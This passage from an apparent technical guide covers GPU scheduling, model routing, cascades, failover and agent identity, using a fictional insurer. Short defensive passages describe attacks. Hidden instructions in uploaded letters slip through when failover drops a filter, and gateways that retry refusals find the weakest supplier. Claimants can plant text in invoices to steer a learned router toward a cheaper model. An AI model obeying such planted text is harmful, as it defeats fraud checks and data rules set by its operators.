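where T is the job's age, N is its number of past restarts and S is the cost of a restart. Take a job that is ten minutes old and has restarted once, at a cost of 200 seconds. Its r is (600 − 200) ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.5, so a new allocation has to promise twice the current speed. After ten hours and three restarts, r is about 0.98, and a small improvement is enough. On clusters of 44 to 64 GPUs of three types, Sia cut average completion time by 30 to 93% compared with earlier schedulers.

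*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) adds a way to skip Sia's trial runs. The system looks for similar jobs in the cluster's history and starts with their performance records. If it finds none, it tests the job as usual.

These schedulers divide up a fixed set of chips. Fennick has a fixed number of X chips but can rent more or fewer Y chips. *BOA Constrictor* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the size of a rented cluster as part of the scheduling decision, with a limit on average spending. Each extra chip speeds up a job less than the one before. If four chips make a job three times as fast, it finishes in a third of the time but uses a third more chip-hours. From this, the paper concludes that every job should start as soon as it arrives, because waiting does not reduce the work that the customer eventually pays for. It also concludes that the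 number of chips a job gets should depend on the budget and on how well the job uses extra chips, regardless of what else is running.

In tests on Amazon's cloud, BOA Constrictor reduced average completion time by a factor of up to 1.6 at the same budget. The rules assume that the provider can always supply the chips. Fennick cannot count on that, and jobs that need its own X chips may still have to queue.

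### Idle chips in Alibaba's cluster

Most of these results come from simulations or small clusters. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of records from a cluster in daily use at the Chinese company Alibaba, where 81 departments share 155,410 GPUs from several vendors. More than half of the work is answering live requests. The records leave out the initial training of the largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters.

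Alibaba's departments wanted more GPUs while thousands sat idle. Often a job used only some of the GPUs in a machine. If a two-GPU job runs on an eight-GPU machine, a job that needs all eight cannot use the other six. In other machines the GPUs were free, but other jobs had taken the ordinary processors (CPUs) needed to prepare the data. For a job that asked for eight GPUs and 128 CPUs, 28% of the idle GPUs were unusable for such reasons. Earlier research addressed leftover fractions of shared GPUs, but Alibaba's departments rarely run several jobs on one GPU, because the jobs interfere with each other and large models need most of the GPU's memory.

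Large jobs also need GPUs that are close together in the network. Each of Alibaba's access switches, which connect machines to the rest of the network, serves roughly 256 to 512 GPUs of a single type. Keeping a job under one switch raised the bandwidth of a common data exchange by 27%, so users often require it. The cluster had room for 32 jobs of 128 Nvidia H20 GPUs each if jobs could span several switches, but only 17 if each had to stay under one. For Nvidia's A100, the same restriction reduced the number from eight to none.

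Departments also held GPUs in reserve for the daytime peak, failures and special events. Around midnight, the capacity they were willing to lend reached 10,000 GPU-hours.

### Moving jobs and lending reserved chips

Alibaba recovers idle GPUs scattered across machines by moving jobs. Suppose three of Fennick's four-chip machines have four idle chips between them, and Fennick wants to start a copy of model A, which needs four chips in one machine. Machine 1 runs a two-chip job, machine 2 runs a two-chip job and a one-chip job, and machine 3 runs a three-chip job. The scheduler moves the one-chip job from machine 2 to machine 3, and then the two-chip job from machine 1 to machine 2. This empties machine 1, so the copy can start there.

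Alibaba's algorithm looks for such chains of up to three moves. It divides the cluster into groups of 500 machines to search them in parallel, and runs up to five rounds of searches. It starts a job's new copy before stopping the old one, so users notice no interruption. It is not allowed to move the 40% of tasks that departments have marked as critical. In a replay of two months of records, the algorithm reduced the number of partly used machines by 20.2% and chose the moves in less than two minutes. An exact solution would be too slow, since a standard solver needed two days for 100 machines.

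Alibaba built SpotGPU to put reserved GPUs to use. It sorts jobs into two priorities. High-priority jobs cost more, and no other job can displace them. Low-priority jobs get a discount but may lose their GPUs at short notice. A department that doesn't need its GPUs for some hours can put a high-priority task on "Standby" in return for a rebate. SpotGPU then replaces the task's main program with a sleep command, which frees the GPUs but leaves the container in place so the task can restart quickly.

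When a department wants its GPUs back, SpotGPU signals the low-priority job to stop and gives it up to 60 seconds to save its work. Jobs took an average of 13 seconds to do so, and SpotGPU had to kill fewer than 5% of them. Low-priority jobs used about 90% of the GPU time that departments offered.

A new high-priority job first looks for free GPUs. If there are none, SpotGPU stops the low-priority jobs that would lose the least work. It calculates the cost of stopping a job as

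cost = number of GPUs × time since the last checkpoint

Suppose model A needs four more chips at Fennick. One machine runs a four-chip job that saved its progress 50 minutes ago, so stopping it would waste 200 chip-minutes. Another runs two two-chip jobs that saved their progress 10 and 20 minutes ago. Stopping both would waste only 60 chip-minutes (2 × 10 + 2 × 20), so the scheduler chooses that machine. At Alibaba, the full scheduling method shortened low-priority tasks by 24% compared with a simpler one that randomly chose which tasks to stop.

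High-priority jobs were allocated 68% of the GPUs, and high- and low-priority jobs together were allocated 93%. Both figures come from the same period, so they aren't a before-and-after comparison of SpotGPU. Some of the low-priority jobs might have run on idle GPUs without it.

Fennick could lend its reserve in the same way. If it keeps eight X chips free for a surge of claims after a storm, a training job can use them until the storm comes. The training job has to save its progress often, and model A has to be able to wait up to a minute for its chips.

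### A better chip that ran slower

Alibaba buys chips from several vendors to avoid depending on one. Li, Yang and colleagues compare one of the non-Nvidia chips, which they call XPU-A, with Nvidia's H20. According to its specifications, XPU-A has twice the H20's memory, 30% more memory bandwidth and 37% more computing power. But when Alibaba first ran generative models on XPU-A, it reached only about 80% of the H20's performance, and users avoided it.

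The cause was software. A standard routine for processing prompts gave some parts of the chip far more work than others, so most parts finished early and waited. Dividing the work differently made this step 1.58 times as fast in one test. Engineers also had to correct a compiler problem that made groups of threads repeat the same calculation instead of sharing it. After these and other changes, XPU-A answered requests slightly faster than the H20 under a light load and 21% faster under a heavier one. Demand for XPU-A chips from high-priority jobs then rose to 2.5 times its previous level. The improvements apply to language models, and image and video models still need separate work.

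*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern among Google's TPUs. Programs tend to run inefficiently on a new type of TPU until engineers adapt the compiler and the models to it. A company of Fennick's size would probably have to wait for the supplier to make these improvements, because few insurers employ people who can fix a compiler.

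More than 99% of jobs at Alibaba specify an exact GPU model, compared with 6% in an earlier study. The scheduler can't choose between GPU types for these jobs, so a method like Gavel's has nothing to optimise. Users do some of the matching themselves by running older kinds of AI model on cheaper GPUs and generative models on newer ones.

But a team that chooses its own chips does not consider what other teams need. Both of Fennick's job classes run faster on X chips. If both teams insist on X and share the 100 chips equally, the photo jobs do 200 units and the text jobs 100, while every Y chip sits idle. Both teams do worse than under the simple equal split. Fennick could charge teams less for Y chips and ask them to list acceptable alternatives, which they can do in a Kubernetes resource claim. However, a team can list a chip only if somebody has tested its job on that chip.

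### Allocated chips and useful work

An allocation of 93% means that jobs hold 93% of the GPUs, even if they use them very little. A manager who saw only this figure would conclude that the cluster was almost full. Among Alibaba's live services, the median utilisation of the GPUs' computing units was 6%. Generative models in this group filled 94% of the GPU memory but used only 5% of the computing units. Low utilisation can be acceptable if a service has to answer quickly at any moment.

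In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) analysed records that Alibaba released and found that 52.7% of job runs placed on a machine never became ready to work. A job can hold its GPUs while it downloads its software or starts its container, then fail before it begins to compute. The figure counts runs, most of them short, so it does not mean that half of all GPU time was lost.

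They then trained a model to predict which jobs would become ready and admitted the most likely ones first. In a replay, the share of the cluster's GPUs held by jobs that never became ready fell from 43.6% to 27.2%. The replay assumes that a job which failed once would have failed in any order and on any machine. The model also uses the number of requests on the same machine, which might not be available until the scheduler has chosen a machine. Under this rule, a team with an unusual job could wait a long time because other people's jobs had failed. Fennick could start with a simpler rule that takes chips back from any job that is not ready after, say, 15 minutes.

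Google measures how much useful work its TPUs do by multiplying three ratios. The figures in the last column are invented for Fennick.

| Ratio | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | Fennick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scheduling** | Time when a job has all its chips at once | Total chip time in the fleet | 0.95 |
| **Runtime** | Time spent on progress that the job has saved | Time when a job has all its chips at once | 0.80 |
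| **Program** | Time the calculation would take at the chip's theoretical peak | Time it actually took | 0.50 |

Fennick's result is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 38%. Its scheduling ratio is already 0.95, so it would gain little from a better scheduler and should improve its programs first. The runtime ratio excludes any work that a job loses when it stops between checkpoints. A control plane that stops jobs too often therefore lowers the runtime ratio, even if it keeps every chip allocated. Wongpanich and colleagues report a scheduling ratio above 95% for jobs of all sizes in Google's fleet, which the company achieved partly by choosing carefully which jobs to stop.

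### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and reads the cache for each token. Prefill mainly needs computing power, while decode mainly needs memory bandwidth and enough memory for the cache.

An operator can therefore run prompt processing and decode on separate groups of chips and choose suitable chips for each. Older chips with plenty of memory bandwidth might handle decode while newer ones process prompts. The operator can also add chips to one phase without adding them to the other.

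However, the cache has to move from one group to the other before the answer can continue. Suppose a long claim file produces a cache of 2 gigabytes and the split saves half a second of computing. Over a link that carries 10 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes 0.2 seconds, so the customer gets an answer sooner. At 1 gigabyte a second, it takes two seconds, so the answer arrives later than it would without the split. Fennick's X and Y chips are in different data centres, so it should not divide a request between them. Fennick would also have to protect the cache like the customer's file, because the cache is derived from it.

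At Alibaba, the average daily number of GPUs serving models with the two phases divided rose from 1,041 to 3,841 during the six months. But users chose the same type of GPU for both phases because, according to Li, Yang and colleagues, mixed types were complicated to deploy and would have slowed the network connection. GPUs under one access switch are all of the same type, so a mixed pair has to communicate across switches. Dividing the phases was evidently useful to these departments even without different chips.

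### Scheduling whole agent workflows

An agent may call a model many times to complete one task, but the customer notices only how long the whole task takes. If the scheduler treats every call as a separate request, a task that needs ten calls may have to queue ten times.

Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAGENT*, present a scheduler for such tasks, HexAGenT, which runs on separate groups of prefill and decode chips. It cannot plan a task from start to finish, since the agent decides on its next call only after it has the last answer. Instead, it estimates how long the calls known so far would take if the task had the cluster to itself, and updates the estimate whenever a new call appears. For each waiting call, it calculates

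urgency = (time since the task began + expected time until this call finishes) ÷ estimated time for the task alone

Suppose one Fennick claim began 30 seconds ago, its next call will take 10 seconds, and the task alone would take 20 seconds. Its urgency is (30 + 10) / 20 = 2. Another claim began 40 seconds ago, its next call will take 20 seconds, and the task alone would take 60 seconds, so its urgency is (40 + 20) / 60 = 1. HexAGenT serves the claim with urgency 2 first, although the other has been in the system longer. It then picks the pair of prefill and decode chips that should finish the call earliest, including time spent waiting in queues and transferring the cache.

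Peng and colleagues measured the shortest time limit that 95% of tasks could meet, relative to how long each task takes when run alone. On clusters that mixed three types of Nvidia GPU, HexAGenT lowered this limit by an average of 13.0% compared with the best alternative, and by 24.5% when 99% of tasks had to meet it. (The paper's abstract gives higher averages, of 20.1% and 33.0%.) On clusters with a single type of GPU, the reductions were larger, at 23 to 25% for the 95% limit and 34 to 37% for the 99% limit. Much of the benefit therefore comes from treating the calls as parts of one task, which an operator can do without buying different chips.

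How agents exchange messages also affects how much work the chips get through. In *Software-Defined Agentic Serving*, Agarwal, Laju and colleagues (2026) use the example of one agent that writes code and another that tests it. The first can send all its functions together, send them one at a time, or stream each token as it appears. Streaming gives quick feedback when the system is quiet, while large batches avoid extra work when it is busy. With current protocols, developers usually hard-code the method.

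Agarwal and colleagues borrow the design of software-defined networking. A central controller reads load figures from every agent and changes how the agents communicate. Each agent has to support only two commands from the controller, one to set a parameter and one to restore its default. A small piece of code inside each agent translates these commands into the agent's own settings.

In a prototype, choosing the method according to load improved throughput by up to 3.6 times. That figure compares a good choice with a bad one at the same load, so a team already using a suitable method would gain less. In another test, with two copies of the testing agent, balancing the load and moving the cache between them in advance gave 2.3 times the performance of no balancing. The prototype had only two or three agents and one kind of task. The approach also depends on suppliers adding the two commands,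 which Fennick can insist on only when it negotiates a contract.

### The argument over mixed hardware

A company can own several types of chip and still run each job on a single type. The evidence for spreading one job over several types is weaker.

Buying chips from a second vendor protects the buyer against shortages and price rises, and can provide somewhere to move work if the first vendor withdraws capacity. Organisations also keep older chips when they buy new ones, to spread the purchase cost over more years, according to *Tangram* (2026). Unpopular chips may also be easier to get in large blocks. Alibaba's cluster had room for 77 jobs that each used 128 XPU-A chips under a single switch, compared with 17 jobs of the same size on H20 chips.

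The start-ups Callosum and Gimlet Labs promote running AI on mixed hardware. Their argument may be right, but they have a commercial interest in it, so a buyer should ask for a trial on its own jobs, with the costs of porting and data transfer included.

Porting can determine whether adding a second type of chip saves money. Suppose X chips cost €2.00 an hour and Y chips €1.20, and Fennick's text jobs have never run on Y. At the speeds in the first table, a unit of text work costs €1.00 on X and €0.80 on Y. The 100 Y chips do 150 units an hour, saving €30. If porting costs €90,000, Fennick recovers the money after 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous use. But if the software reaches only 80% of the expected speed, as XPU-A did at first, a Y chip does 1.2 units an hour. Each unit then costs €1.00, the same as on X, and Fennick never recovers the porting cost.

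Spreading one job over several types of chip may leave the faster chips waiting for the slower ones and send data across slower links. Planning software also has to consider many more arrangements, which can leave less room for other optimizations. In one comparison, Metis, which plans how to divide training among different GPUs, was up to two times slower than Aceso, a planner that ignores the differences. Aceso could choose, for each operation, whether to store or recompute intermediate results, and this helped more than accounting for GPU types. *Tangram* therefore hides the differences from existing planners, so that operators can keep the planners' other strengths.

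Alibaba's users made a similar choice. They had more than ten types of GPU available, but fewer than 1% of their jobs used more than one type. This was partly because of missing software and a network with only one type of GPU under each switch, both of which an operator could change. For now, Fennick should run each job on one type of chip, port the text jobs to Y if a trial confirms the speed, and keep model A together in its own hall. A tested version of model A for Y chips, even a slower one, would still be useful as a backup when too many X chips fail.

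## Choosing a model and a supplier for each request

Fennick's scheduler decides which chips run model A. But many of the company's requests could go to any of its three models, two of which run on other companies' chips. The gateway and its model router choose where to send each request.

### What a gateway does with a request

According to *What is an LLM control plane?*, a blog post from Mozilla.ai, which is building a product of this kind, a gateway gives programs one address instead of five, holds the suppliers' keys and enforces rate limits. Fennick's gateway also applies the company's rules to each request. Suppose an agent wants a summary of a garage's repair estimate:

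1. **Authenticate.** The gateway checks the agent's login and looks up its record. The agent has no keys for models B and C, because the gateway keeps them, so it cannot call those models by another route.
2. **Apply data rules.** The gateway checks where the document came from and searches it for personal data. If it finds any, only model A stays on the list of permitted models. This estimate contains none, so all three stay.
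3. **Choose a model.** The router picks model B from the list.
4. **Translate the format.** The agent writes all its requests in one format. The gateway rewrites this one for B's supplier, including the names of the fields, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the way of attaching images.
5. **Send.** The gateway adds the supplier's key, sends the request and starts a timer.
6. **Retry or fail over.** If the supplier reports that it is busy, the gateway waits and tries again, with a longer pause each time. After three failures it sends the request to another model on the list, which engineers call failover.
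7. **Record the cost.** The gateway multiplies the tokens used by the price, charges the agent's budget, and stores the name of the model that answered.

The control plane has to apply the data rules before it chooses a model, and failover has to choose only from the models those rules allow. Otherwise, the control plane could send customers' addresses to an outside supplier when model A is down. If A is down and the file contains personal data, the request should wait or go to an employee.

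Retries can also cost money, as when the request for more Y chips timed out. The gateway should treat a timed-out request as possibly charged until the bill arrives.

### Rules, predictors and cascades

The simplest router follows fixed rules, such as sending photographs to model B and routine letters to model C. Staff can read the rules, and the same kind of request always goes to the same model. But somebody has to update the rules when a supplier releases a new model, and a rule about letters cannot separate an easy letter from a difficult one.

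A learned router tries to make that distinction. It predicts how likely each model is to answer a request correctly and weighs this against the price. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the trade-off as

score = (1 − λ) × predicted chance of a correct answer − λ × cost

where the cost is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the operator sets λ between 0 (only quality counts) and 1 (only cost counts). Suppose the router gives model B a 95% chance at a cost of 1, and model C an 85% chance at a cost of 0.1. With λ at 0.2, B scores 0.56 and C scores 0.66, so the request goes to C. With λ at 0.05, B wins by 0.85 to 0.80.

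Some routers make the prediction with the nearest-neighbour method. They turn the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, find the most similar past requests, and pick the model that did best on those. Other routers use a trained neural network. RouteLLM, an early example from 2024, learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers and chose between a strong model and a weak one.

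A cascade calls a cheap model first, then a more expensive one if a checker scores the answer too low. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2023, made this approach well known. According to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), FrugalGPT cut costs by 98% in the best case. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) also describes hybrids that choose the best next model after each answer and can skip models that are unlikely to help.

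### Learned routers against the best single model

Before Fennick buys or trains a router, it should ask whether the router does better than sending every request to one good model. Many papers compared a new router with only a few others, using models and questions its developers had chosen. Since 2025, several benchmarks have tested many routers under the same conditions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, collected about 390,000 answers from 33 models on 21 sets of questions. They trained each router on 70% of the questions, tested it on the remaining 30%, and repeated this five times. One part of the benchmark used 20 small models of similar size and ignored cost. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies:

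| How the model is chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **At random** | 48.8% |
| **RouterDC** (learned) | 61.3% |
| **Best single model for everything** | 68.0% |
| **GraphRouter** (learned) | 70.3% |
| **EmbedLLM** (learned) | 71.2% |
| **MODEL-SAT** (learned) | 71.9% |
| **Avengers** (groups similar questions) | 71.9% |
| **Best model for each set of questions** | 73.1% |
| **Oracle** | 91.6% |

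The oracle is a reference point that no real router can match, because it sees all the answers before picking a correct one, if there is any. The best routers beat the best single model by about four points. Avengers matched MODEL-SAT without training a neural network. It sorts questions into 64 groups and uses the model that did best in each. This suggests that most of the gain comes from broad distinctions, such as sending mathematics to one model and programming to another. Fennick could write many of these as fixed rules.

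The other part of the benchmark used 13 large models with very different prices, and the best of them was GPT-5. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. But the early routers FrugalGPT and HybridLLM struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was one of the models it could choose.

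*The Routing Plateau* tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On average, only 0.22 percentage points separated the top five. The nearest-neighbour method came within 0.4 points of the best on every benchmark, which agrees with an earlier result in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025). The best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Luck explains little of this gap. When Lu, Zhang and colleagues asked every model each question ten times on one benchmark and counted the majority result, 93% of the gap remained.

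The paper attributes the gap to routers learning which models are strong in general, but not which one will succeed on a particular hard question. Most of the gap came from questions that few models could answer. Two good routers sometimes chose different models for as many as 70% of questions yet had nearly the same accuracy, because switching from one router to the other gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Using a larger network, more thorough training, and 300,000 training questions instead of 23,000 raised accuracy by only 1.24 points. The paper suggests that routers need to see part of a model's attempt as well as the question.

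Averages can also hide where a gain comes from. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), always using the largest model scored 70.9%, while RouterDC and GraphRouter scored 63.7% and 65.4%. The paper's own router scored 73.6%, but its lead over the largest model came from one of the five test sets, where it scored 43% and the largest model scored 29%. On the other four, the router averaged 81.2% and the largest model 81.3%.

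Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *RouterEval*, which used records from more than 8,500 models. They found that a capable router improves as it gets more models to choose from, and can beat the best of them, though most existing routers still had much room for improvement. Fennick has only three models, so it has little to gain from this effect.

Routers seem to save money more reliably than they improve quality. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions and compared each with the strongest model it could choose. Two cut costs by roughly 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. Another cost 3.8 times as much as its strongest model and was no more accurate. The routers chose from different sets of models, so their ranking partly reflects the models available to them.

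Fennick should start with the best single model its data rules allow, then test a nearest-neighbour router on its own settled claims. It should pay for a more elaborate router only if that router beats both the single model and the nearest-neighbour router.

### What a cascade saves

Suppose Fennick's staff send questions about policy wording, which contain no personal data, to a cascade. A call to model C costs $0.002 and a call to model B costs $0.03. The checker accepts 70% of C's answers, and the other 30% of questions go on to B. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the average cost of a two-model cascade as

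average cost = cheap call + share escalated × expensive call

For Fennick this is $0.002 + 0.3 × $0.03, or $0.011 a question, 63% less than sending everything to B. The cascade is cheaper than B alone if the checker accepts more than 0.002 ÷ 0.03, or about 7%, of C's answers. These figures exclude the checker's cost.

Now suppose 4% of the accepted answers and 5% of the escalated ones are wrong. The total error is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 5%, or 4.3%. Model B's 5% error rate comes only from the questions that C could not answer well, which are probably harder than average, so the cascade's lower total doesn't show that it is more accurate than B alone. To compare them, Fennick needs to know how B would have done on the other 70%.

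If B would have got 2% of those wrong, its total error rate would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5%, or 2.9%. For every 1,000 questions, the cascade then saves $19 and causes 14 more wrong answers, so it saves about $1.36 for each extra error. That may be acceptable for a question that an employee will check anyway, but not for a letter that refuses a claim. If B would also have got 4% wrong, the cascade saves the $19 without losing accuracy. Fennick can estimate B's error rate on these questions by sending it a random 2% of those that C has already answered and having an employee compare the two models' answers. This would add about 4% to the bill, plus the employee's time.

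A cascade can be more accurate than either of its models. *Smart Model Routing* gives the example of two models that are each right half the time. If a perfect checker escalates the wrong answers and the second model gets half of those right, the cascade is right 75% of the time. Real checkers are less reliable, and models tend to fail on the same questions.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, measured how much of this gain remains. He built cascades from eight models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine kinds of confidence score, most of which used the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it writes. At the same budget, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

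Bouchard's explanation is that a low score can mean either that the current model made an error the next one would avoid, or that the question is hard for every model. In the second case, escalation costs money and produces another wrong answer. A useful checker therefore has to predict whether the next model would do better. Fennick can read token probabilities from model A, but can read them from B and C only if the suppliers provide them.

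A cascade also makes the bill harder to predict. If a new insurance product brings in unfamiliar questions and the checker accepts only 40% of C's answers, the average cost rises from $0.011 to $0.020. Escalated questions also take longer, because two models run one after the other.

### When another model takes over

Models are not interchangeable, even when a gateway can translate a request from one supplier's format to another's, because several differences between them remain.

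Models differ in how they call tools. One may make a single call at a time and another three at once, and an agent built for single calls may run only the first of the three. Some models cannot call tools at all. GPT-5-Chat, for example, cannot, so it has no score on the tool-use test in *LLMRouterBench*. Models also respond differently to the same instructions. If Fennick has adjusted a prompt until model B reliably requests missing documents, model C may respond to that prompt by guessing what the documents contain.

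Switching models also changes the safeguards. A model learns in training which requests to refuse, and its supplier may run separate filters on prompts and answers. Suppose B's supplier filters out hidden instructions in uploaded letters and C's does not. When B has an outage and the gateway fails over to C, the agent keeps working without that filter, and its own log may not show the change. Fennick should run the filters it depends on in its own gateway, where they apply to every model.

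The gateway also has to distinguish a refusal from a failure. If it treats a refusal as an error and tries the next model, it will keep going until it finds the supplier with the weakest restrictions. A refusal should go back to the agent or to an employee.

Failover is even harder with agents, because the new model may have to continue work that another model began. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Handoff Tax* on 500 real software problems, using a cheap and an expensive model from each of two suppliers. They interrupted one model partway through a task and let the other finish.

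Switching from a cheaper model to a stronger one worked poorly when the stronger model received the full record of the earlier work. With Anthropic's models, the stronger model solved 79% of the tasks at $0.72 each when it worked alone, but 69% at $1.61 each when it took over from the cheaper one. Discarding the cheaper model's work and starting again would have cost $0.90 per task. With OpenAI's models, switching cost less than using the stronger model throughout, but it recovered only 36% of the difference in quality between the two models. Deleting the conversation while keeping the edited files raised this to 84%.

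By contrast, the cheaper model did better when it took over with the stronger model's conversation than without it. So a gateway that switches from a strong model to a weak one should pass on the full record, while one that switches from weak to strong should pass on the results and leave out most of the reasoning. Both models in each test came from the same supplier, and changing supplier could cause further problems. If Fennick deletes the conversation, it should still give the new model a list of the actions already taken, so the agent does not repeat a payment.

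A router can also choose a model during a task. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) describes a router that monitors an agent's progress and decides whether and when to hand the rest of the task to a larger model. A router that chooses once, before the task begins, has less information but never interrupts the work.

Routers can change models even without an outage. Wiggers (2026) notes in *Don't Build Around Today's Model. Build for the AI Control Plane* that Microsoft Foundry's model router refreshes its set of models automatically, and that a customer's earlier tests then no longer apply. He recommends a fixed model version for regulated decisions. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so Fennick could at least detect a change. For claims decisions, Fennick should choose a backup model in advance and test the whole agent with it, including its tool use and refusals. If no backup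 passes, the agent should stop when its model is unavailable.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Answers can also get worse while the customer keeps using the same model from the same supplier. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all three. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some answers worse, as Anthropic describes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

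From 5 August, Anthropic misrouted about 0.8% of requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4, sending them to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August misrouted more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to the model were affected. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones probably would too. About 30% of people who used the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

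On 25 August, a wrong setting on TPU servers began to corrupt output by giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some programs contained obvious errors. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

Also on 25 August, new code exposed an existing fault in the TPU compiler. A model picks each token it writes from the most probable candidates, and a fast approximate method for finding them sometimes dropped the most probable one. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The fault probably also affected some requests to two other models.

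The first fault lasted a month. Anthropic's tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made bad answers hard to examine. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports look contradictory. When complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

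A customer would have found these faults even harder to detect. Suppose Fennick tests model B every day on its 500 settled claims, and B normally gets 90% right. Chance moves the result by up to about 2.6 points on most days. If a misrouted request is 20 points less likely to succeed, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests lowers the average by 0.16 points, which Fennick would not notice. A fault that affects 16% of requests lowers it by 3.2 points, just enough to stand out. But Fennick could not tell from the score whether the supplier had a fault or had quietly switched to a cheaper model.

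A fault can also affect some routes to a model much more than others. At the worst point, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but only 0.18% of those made through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and fewer than 0.0004% of those made through Google's Vertex AI. A second route to the same model would therefore have been a better backup than a different model. Fennick should record each request's route so that it can compare routes when complaints come in.

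The software around a model can also lower quality. Willison (2026) describes a later case in which users complained about Claude Code for two months, although the models were working properly. One of three causes was a March 2026 change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.

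### Hard limits outside the router

A learned router reads the request, so whoever writes the request can influence the choice. *RouterArena* measured how often routers kept the same choice when a question had different wording or typos. Many routers, including commercial ones, often changed their choice. These changes to the questions were not meant to steer the router, so a person who tries different wordings on purpose should have at least as much effect.

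A Fennick employee might discover that calling a question "complex" gets an answer from the expensive model, which is harmless. A claimant has a stronger motive to influence the router, and could upload an invoice containing text that makes a claim look routine, so that the router picks a cheap model that is worse at spotting forged documents.

The usual defence is to enforce the important limits with fixed rules outside the learned router. These rules determine which models are permitted before the router runs, and the gateway checks the router's choice against that list before sending the request. According to Wiggers, Microsoft's router supports such limits by letting customers restrict it to approved models and to the regions their rules allow.

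The rules should rely on facts that the writer of a request cannot change. A program that searches text for personal data can miss an address with unusual spelling, so Fennick should treat every file from the claims database as personal, whatever the search finds. For every claim above €2,000, it can also require a model that has passed its forgery tests, taking the amount from the claims system instead of the letter. Users can still influence which of the remaining models the router chooses, so each list should contain only models that Fennick would accept for the task.

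## Giving agents identities, permissions and budgets

The gateway can apply its rules only if it can identify the agent that sent a request. In the van claim, the agent sent proof of its identity. Identifying the agent alone is not enough, because each request involves several parties and Fennick may need to limit or stop any one of them.

### Five identities behind one request

Suppose Ines, a claims handler, asks the claims agent to settle the van case. The agent needs the price of a new rear door, so it asks a parts agent from a second supplier.

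| Identity | In the van case | What Fennick can do with a separate record of it |
|---|---|---|
| **User** | Ines | Check that she may settle this claim |
| **Agent's software** | Claims agent, version 3.2 | Block a faulty version everywhere |
| **Running instance** | Copy 14, started at 13:58 | Stop one process and leave the others working |
| **Model** | Model A, version of 2 November | Find every estimate that a faulty version produced |
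| **Delegated agent** | The second supplier's parts agent | Find out who else received data about the case |

The model needs no login because it only returns text, but the gateway should record which version produced it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. Fennick needs both a lasting entry for the software, with its supplier and responsible employee, and a temporary identity for each running copy.

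Suppose all 40 agents shared one service account (a login for programs) called "claims-bot". One morning, staff find that claims-bot changed the bank details of 30 customers overnight. They cannot tell from the log which agent made the changes, or for whom. The account has every permission that any of the 40 agents needs, so even the agent that writes letters could have made them. Fennick also cannot disable the account without stopping all 40 agents.

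Lending an agent an employee's login is no better, because the log would then show that Ines changed the bank details. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as a common shortcut. It is especially harmful in financial transactions, where a company must be able to prove who did what. An agent can also obtain a password while it works, for example through elicitation, a feature of the tool protocol MCP that lets an agent ask the user for more information. The protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

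Long-lived keys cause similar trouble. Anyone with a copy of a static API key can use it, and it usually gives access to the whole service. NIST points out that people often leave such keys in configuration files and logs, where other people and agents can find them.

### A delegated call across two suppliers

Existing standards let Fennick avoid shared logins. Most of them build on OAuth, in which a program receives a token instead of the user's password. The token is usually a signed list of permissions with an expiry time. In this example, the claims agent runs on Fennick's machines, and the parts agent runs on those of Fennick's supplier.

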